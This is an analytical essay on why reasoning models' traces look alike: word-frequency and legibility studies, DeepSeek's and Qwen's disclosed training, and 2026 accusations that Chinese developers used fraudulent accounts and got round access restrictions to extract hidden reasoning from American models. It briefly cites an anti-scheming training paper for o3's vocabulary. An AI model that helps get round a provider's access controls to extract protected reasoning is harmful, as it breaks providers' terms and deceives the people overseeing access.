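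Some differences between models' traces seem to come from differences in training. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, from Microsoft, repeatedly checks that its answer will be in the required format, even on code questions where it is no more accurate than AceReason. Chen and colleagues connect this to training, in which a program can reward only the answers it can find. ByteDance trained Seed-Coder's reasoning only on code, and the model wrote a Python function for 20% of mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B reasoned with code on only 2%, and in those the question itself included code for a diagram.

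The same experiments also show why people find the traces alike, since differences that are statistically clear may not be obvious to a reader. When Chen and colleagues simply showed Llama a few labelled traces and asked it to identify new ones, it did little better than guessing on most MATH-500 comparisons. Phi was the exception, at 85–88%.

These tests mostly concern what models do rather than the words they use. Measuring returns to earlier reasoning directly would avoid relying on wording, and Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Topology of Reasoning*. They sorted each step into one of 200 groups according to the model's internal activity and counted a cycle when a trace left a group and later came back. On MATH-500, 75% of an R1-Distill Qwen model's traces contained a cycle, compared with 6% of its base model's. But one group consists largely of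 additions, so two unrelated sums would count as a return, and longer traces have more chances to return to any group. Minegishi and colleagues also compared only this pair of related models at length, so their results don't show how far different developers' models share the pattern.

### Common words, rare words and illegible text

A shared word is stronger evidence of copying when models are less likely to use it without copying. Suppose 80% of independently trained reasoning models would write "wait", and 95% of models trained on R1's traces would. Finding the word multiplies the odds of copying by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If 0.1% of independently trained models would use some odd phrase, but 20% of models trained on R1's traces would, finding it multiplies the odds by 200. These percentages are invented, but they show why one rare phrase can be stronger evidence of copying than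 hundreds of uses of "wait".

Even a rare shared phrase doesn't show that one model copied another, because both may have been trained on the same unusual forum posts. If two models check their work in similar ways but use different words, independent emergence is more likely, but not certain, because a student model can learn its teacher's way of working without its keywords.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that the raw traces of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, use words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in unusual ways, and that this vocabulary became more common over reinforcement learning. Training can therefore give a model verbal habits of its own, and doesn't lead every model towards "wait" and "hmm". If another company's model used these words in the same odd ways, ordinary web text would be hard to credit as the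 source, because OpenAI doesn't publish o3's raw traces.

Reasoning models differ in how legible their traces are. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' traces were much more readable. Harder questions produced less legible traces, and accuracy fell sharply when models could use only the legible parts of their traces. Yet across repeated attempts at the same question, Jose found no real correlation between illegibility and performance.

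The way the hosting company ran R1 may explain much of its result. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note, repeats the R1 test with the same code but a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. A comment on the note reports similar difficulty reproducing the R1 result. Until researchers repeat the tests on models they run themselves, illegibility is poor evidence of a link between R1 and QwQ.

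Training settings can also produce strange text without any new teacher. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that some runs training R1-Distill models on mathematics problems combined high accuracy with nonsensical tokens, especially at high sampling temperatures. Two developers who used similar settings could therefore both end up with garbled traces. The specific nonsense should still differ between separate runs, so it would be useful to check whether R1 and QwQ produce the same strange words.

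## What developers disclose about training, and the evidence of copying

A shared phrase can be evidence of copying only if the supposed teacher's traces were available when the student was trained. Release dates therefore rule out some teachers. Developers' accounts of training, though mostly short, sometimes rule out more.

| Release | Date | Training that the developer disclosed | Other developers' traces readable by then |
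|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | Reinforcement learning on its chain of thought | None from a comparable model |
| DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | Reinforcement learning, without details | o1's samples |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | No recipe for its reasoning | o1's samples; R1-Lite-Preview, for about a week |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | Training to generate a "thinking process" | o1's samples, R1-Lite-Preview, QwQ-32B-Preview |
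| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Cold start, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, more reinforcement learning | o1's samples, QwQ-32B-Preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | A "cold-start checkpoint", then reinforcement learning | All the earlier ones, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Fine-tuning on long traces, then reinforcement learning; smaller models distilled from larger ones | The same as for QwQ-32B, plus Gemini 2.5 |

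QwQ-32B-Preview is the most informative entry. It wrote "Wait, but maybe I miscounted" about two months before R1 came out, so it can't have learned the habit from R1. R1-Lite-Preview's traces had been visible on DeepSeek's chat site for only about a week when QwQ was released. Fine-tuning on a small set of traces is quick, but to copy them Qwen would also have had to collect the traces, test the model and prepare the release within that week.

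o1 is harder to rule out. OpenAI's samples had been public since September, and although there were too few to make a useful training set, Qwen's staff could have used them as a pattern when writing or generating examples. The team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had also turned o1-mini's summaries into training data by about the same date, and another developer could have done this too. There is no evidence that Qwen did.

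QwQ-32B-Preview was probably trained partly on example traces of some kind. Kou and colleagues found that zero-RL on Qwen2.5 models almost never introduced "wait". If the preview started from one of those models, as the later QwQ-32B did, reinforcement learning alone probably would not have taught it to use the word. But Qwen could have written the examples itself or selected them from its own model's output, so this is not evidence that they came from another developer.

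The possible teachers for R1 include QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose traces outsiders could read before January 2025. But DeepSeek already had its own reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, which it released before either of those. Release dates rule out very little from March 2025 onwards, because any developer could by then have collected many traces from R1.

### How DeepSeek designed R1's manner

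DeepSeek describes R1's cold start in unusual detail. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motive "primarily product-driven" because users tend to find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's own thoughts. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that start by making sense of the problem and then reason in detail, with reflection and verification. The paper acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model too much.

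It made the examples from R1-Zero's output:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied problems and sampled several R1-Zero traces for each.
2. It kept traces that had a correct answer and a readable format, and filtered out those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. A language model used these rewritten traces as a guide and rewrote more in the same style.
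5. People checked the model's rewrites.

DeepSeek also used its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to polish the reasoning and, where necessary, translate it into the language of the question. DeepSeek instructed the model to keep the solution shown after the trace concise, avoid colloquial language and add no new reasoning, so the contrast between R1's conversational traces and its tidy answers was deliberate.

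DeepSeek designed traces even for trivial sums. To keep answers to simple questions short, it gave DeepSeek-V3 sample responses to imitate, including one that begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4" and reaches 9 without a check. R1 still re-checked at least one easy problem, since Marjanović and colleagues found that it repeatedly confirmed its answer of three in the problem about bolts of fibre.

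Later training did little to encourage the conversational style directly. In the first round of reinforcement learning after the cold start, the reward for keeping to one language was the share of a trace's words in the intended language. In the second round, a reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek used this kind of preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. A safety model checked the whole trace, but only for harmful content.

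So R1's conversational manner probably came mainly from the cold-start examples. It survived reinforcement learning, unlike the "Wait," that Kou and colleagues planted in a small Qwen model. One reason may be that DeepSeek renewed the style by fine-tuning R1 on selected samples between its two rounds of reinforcement learning.

People at DeepSeek chose R1's way of talking, and anyone who later trained on R1's traces copied that choice. This part of R1's history is therefore neither independent emergence nor distillation from a competitor. The first person and the conversational tone are more clearly DeepSeek's choice than "wait", which R1-Zero already wrote often by the end of its training. The annotators may have added or removed some uses of the word. Outsiders can run both R1-Zero and R1, so they could count markers on the same problems to see how much changed.

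DeepSeek may also have partly designed the opening of R1's traces. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 normally begins by restating the problem, which matches DeepSeek's stated preference. Human solutions often restate the problem too, so this feature alone would be weak evidence of copying.

A deliberate choice of style, such as having a model write "I" instead of "we", should be a better clue to copying than the model's habit of checking its work, because a reward for correct answers doesn't favour either pronoun. The clue is imperfect, because another company could choose "I" for the same commercial reason.

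DeepSeek's account of the cold start mentions no traces from other developers. R1-Zero started from a base model whose pre-training data included text from OpenAI's models, though probably not from reasoning models. The annotators may also have read o1's published samples, which could have influenced their idea of how a trace should read. The model would then be imitating o1's style without having been trained on o1's text, and nobody could detect this from the training data.

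### Qwen's cold starts

Qwen disclosed much less about how it trained QwQ-32B. It said that it started from a "cold-start checkpoint" and then applied reinforcement learning, but not where the cold-start traces came from. It could have used traces from its own preview model or from R1, whose traces had been available for about six weeks.

QwQ-32B's wording could have come from R1 or from Qwen's earlier model, QwQ-32B-Preview. QwQ-32B usually writes "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma, as R1's Qwen student does, but the preview used that form before R1 existed. A more useful comparison would look for unusual phrases that QwQ-32B shares with R1 but not with the preview. Many such phrases would suggest that Qwen used R1's traces, while a close match with the preview would suggest that the style came from within the company.

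According to the Qwen3 technical report, Qwen fine-tuned the larger Qwen3 models on long traces before reinforcement learning, and used QwQ-32B to generate candidate solutions for the fine-tuning. The smaller models then learned from the larger ones, so QwQ-32B's style could have passed to the large models and from them to the small ones.

Ten Qwen models that write "wait" are not ten separate cases of the habit emerging, because most of them may have inherited it from the same cold start. The likeness between R1 and Qwen3 is also hard to interpret. Qwen3's distillation took place within its own family, but if QwQ-32B learned from R1, then Qwen3 did too, indirectly. Qwen could settle much of this by disclosing what went into QwQ-32B's cold start.

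### Accusations against Chinese developers

American companies have accused several Chinese developers of training on their models' output without permission. The complaints concern breaches of the terms of service, fraudulent accounts and attempts to obtain reasoning that the companies keep hidden. The companies don't object to distillation itself, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

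The accusations go back to early 2025. Soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated companies including DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026).

The public accusations grew more detailed in February 2026. In a letter to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output. OpenAI added that Chinese developers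 had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to a longer process that combines synthetic data, data cleaning and training on preferences. Google published a similar complaint the same day, describing a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

Anthropic's report followed on 23 February. It accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

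| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek sought written-out reasoning that could serve as training data, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), Anthropic also accused Alibaba, Qwen's parent company, of running the largest such campaign against Claude.

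The US government made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and that DeepSeek has run distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3.

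Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) reported an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", its term for the record a model keeps while working on a task. The activity began in the first week of July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026) adds, from the same post, that about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users matched the pattern OpenAI was looking for, with peaks on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether one group was behind all of it.

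The most recent accusation is also the least well supported. In October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Its sources were unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that no public technical records confirm the claim.

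The accused companies have replied only briefly, if at all. In July 2026, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. According to The Next Web, none of the six companies named in the government advisory answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's progress in AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the Astra report.

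### Whether anyone sought the traces

These accusations can involve three separate claims: that a company sought another model's reasoning, that it trained on what it obtained, and that its model's style came from that training. News reports can easily conflate them. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, writes that OpenAI accused Moonshot of using distillation to improve its own models. OpenAI's post more cautiously describes activity "consistent with adversarial distillation" and attempts that were "not necessarily successful".

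The first claim has the best evidence, because a company that runs a model can see who sends requests and what they ask for. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It reports high confidence in all three attributions and says other companies saw some of the same groups on their platforms. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had recovered full reasoning traces from Claude.

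Outsiders still have to take most of this on trust. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data showing that the alleged campaigns took place. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

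The accusers share information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other developers and to the authorities. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the government advisory includes the claim that MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic had published that claim in February. The agencies may have their own evidence for it, or they may be repeating Anthropic's.

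### Whether the traces went into training

Proving the second claim would normally require access to the accused developer's training data. Anthropic's case against MiniMax comes closest to proof without that access. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. This strongly suggests that MiniMax wanted the output for development, but the traffic does not show what finally went into MiniMax's model.

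The clearest admission of training on a competitor's output concerns an American company, so the practice is not limited to Chinese developers. Elon Musk acknowledged under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to an Engadget report that cites an OpenAI announcement. The report does not specify whether that output included reasoning, so it is not evidence that xAI's models learned to reason in OpenAI's style.

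Even if a developer were proven to have used another model in training, that might not affect how its own model phrases things. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, in effect using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A model trained that way would learn to write answers that Claude rated highly, but would never have to predict Claude's words. Developers can also use another model to generate problems for reinforcement learning, which Anthropic mentions as a possible aim. A model trained on such problems could reason quite differently from the one that wrote them.

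Fine-tuning on Claude's written reasoning would pass on wording more directly. But some of the reasoning DeepSeek allegedly obtained was a reconstruction, like o1-mini's expanded summaries, so its wording may differ from that of Claude's original traces.

### Whether the style came from them

R1's style was already visible in January 2025, so campaigns in 2026 can't have produced it. QwQ-32B and Qwen3 also came out well before the campaign that OpenAI detected in July 2026, and before Alibaba's alleged distillation of Claude and GPT-5, which The Next Web dates to late 2025. According to SecureWorld, the purpose of Alibaba's alleged distillation was to improve Qwen's customer service and handling of agentic tasks, neither of which has much to do with how a model checks a calculation.

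The government's claim about R1 differs in covering 2024. If it is right, DeepSeek used American models' output before R1's release. But most of the models that the agencies list for DeepSeek came out after R1. In SecureWorld's account of the list, these later models include Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The exceptions are several variants of GPT-4.

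R1 is unlikely to have learned to write "wait" from those variants, because chat models of that kind rarely reflect or change approach. GPT-4 output could have improved R1's knowledge or the layout of its answers, but it probably contained little of the repeated checking for which R1 became known.

The agencies may also be using "R1" to refer to more than one model. DeepSeek released the updated R1-0528 in May 2025, when the company could already read full traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5. The later models on the list could therefore have influenced the update. That influence might help explain why students of R1-0528 use "perhaps" and "but" more often than "wait", though nobody has tested this. A change in DeepSeek's own training could have had the same effect.

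The accusations support the three claims to very different degrees:

| Accusation | Reasoning sought | Used in training | Bearing on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and American models, 2024 | Yes, according to the agencies | Alleged by the agencies | Early enough for R1, but GPT-4 models rarely reflect |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported by Anthropic in February 2026 | Yes for DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Anthropic | Inferred from the pattern of requests | Reported a year after R1; the Claude models named for DeepSeek all came out after it |
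| Alibaba and Qwen, late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 output | Alleged by the agencies | Too late for QwQ-32B and the first Qwen3 models |
| People linked to Moonshot, July 2026 | Yes, according to OpenAI; success unclear | Not established | Could affect only later models |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot, GPT-6 Astra | Output; unclear whether it included reasoning | Alleged by unnamed sources | Could affect only the latest models |

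The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much style a model could have picked up. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of Anthropic's total, but about 160 times as many as the 920 traces Hu and colleagues used to give a Qwen model R1's style. A model could therefore learn a style from a campaign too small to notice. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges mostly concerned coding and tool use, so they might have had little effect on how its models write about mathematics.

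Anthropic and OpenAI are best placed to test the third claim because they hold the original traces. They could look for phrases that are common in their own models' hidden reasoning but almost absent from public text, and check whether those phrases became more frequent in an accused developer's models after a campaign. OpenAI could start with o3's odd uses of "disclaim" and "overshadow". Anthropic's February report relies on account records and request patterns, and contains no such comparison.

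Such a test may become harder, because the advisory recommends that companies quietly alter their responses to suspected distillers, for example by shortening the reasoning, taking a different correct route to the answer or varying the style. A student trained on altered responses might look less like its teacher, so finding no match in phrasing would be weaker evidence that no copying took place.
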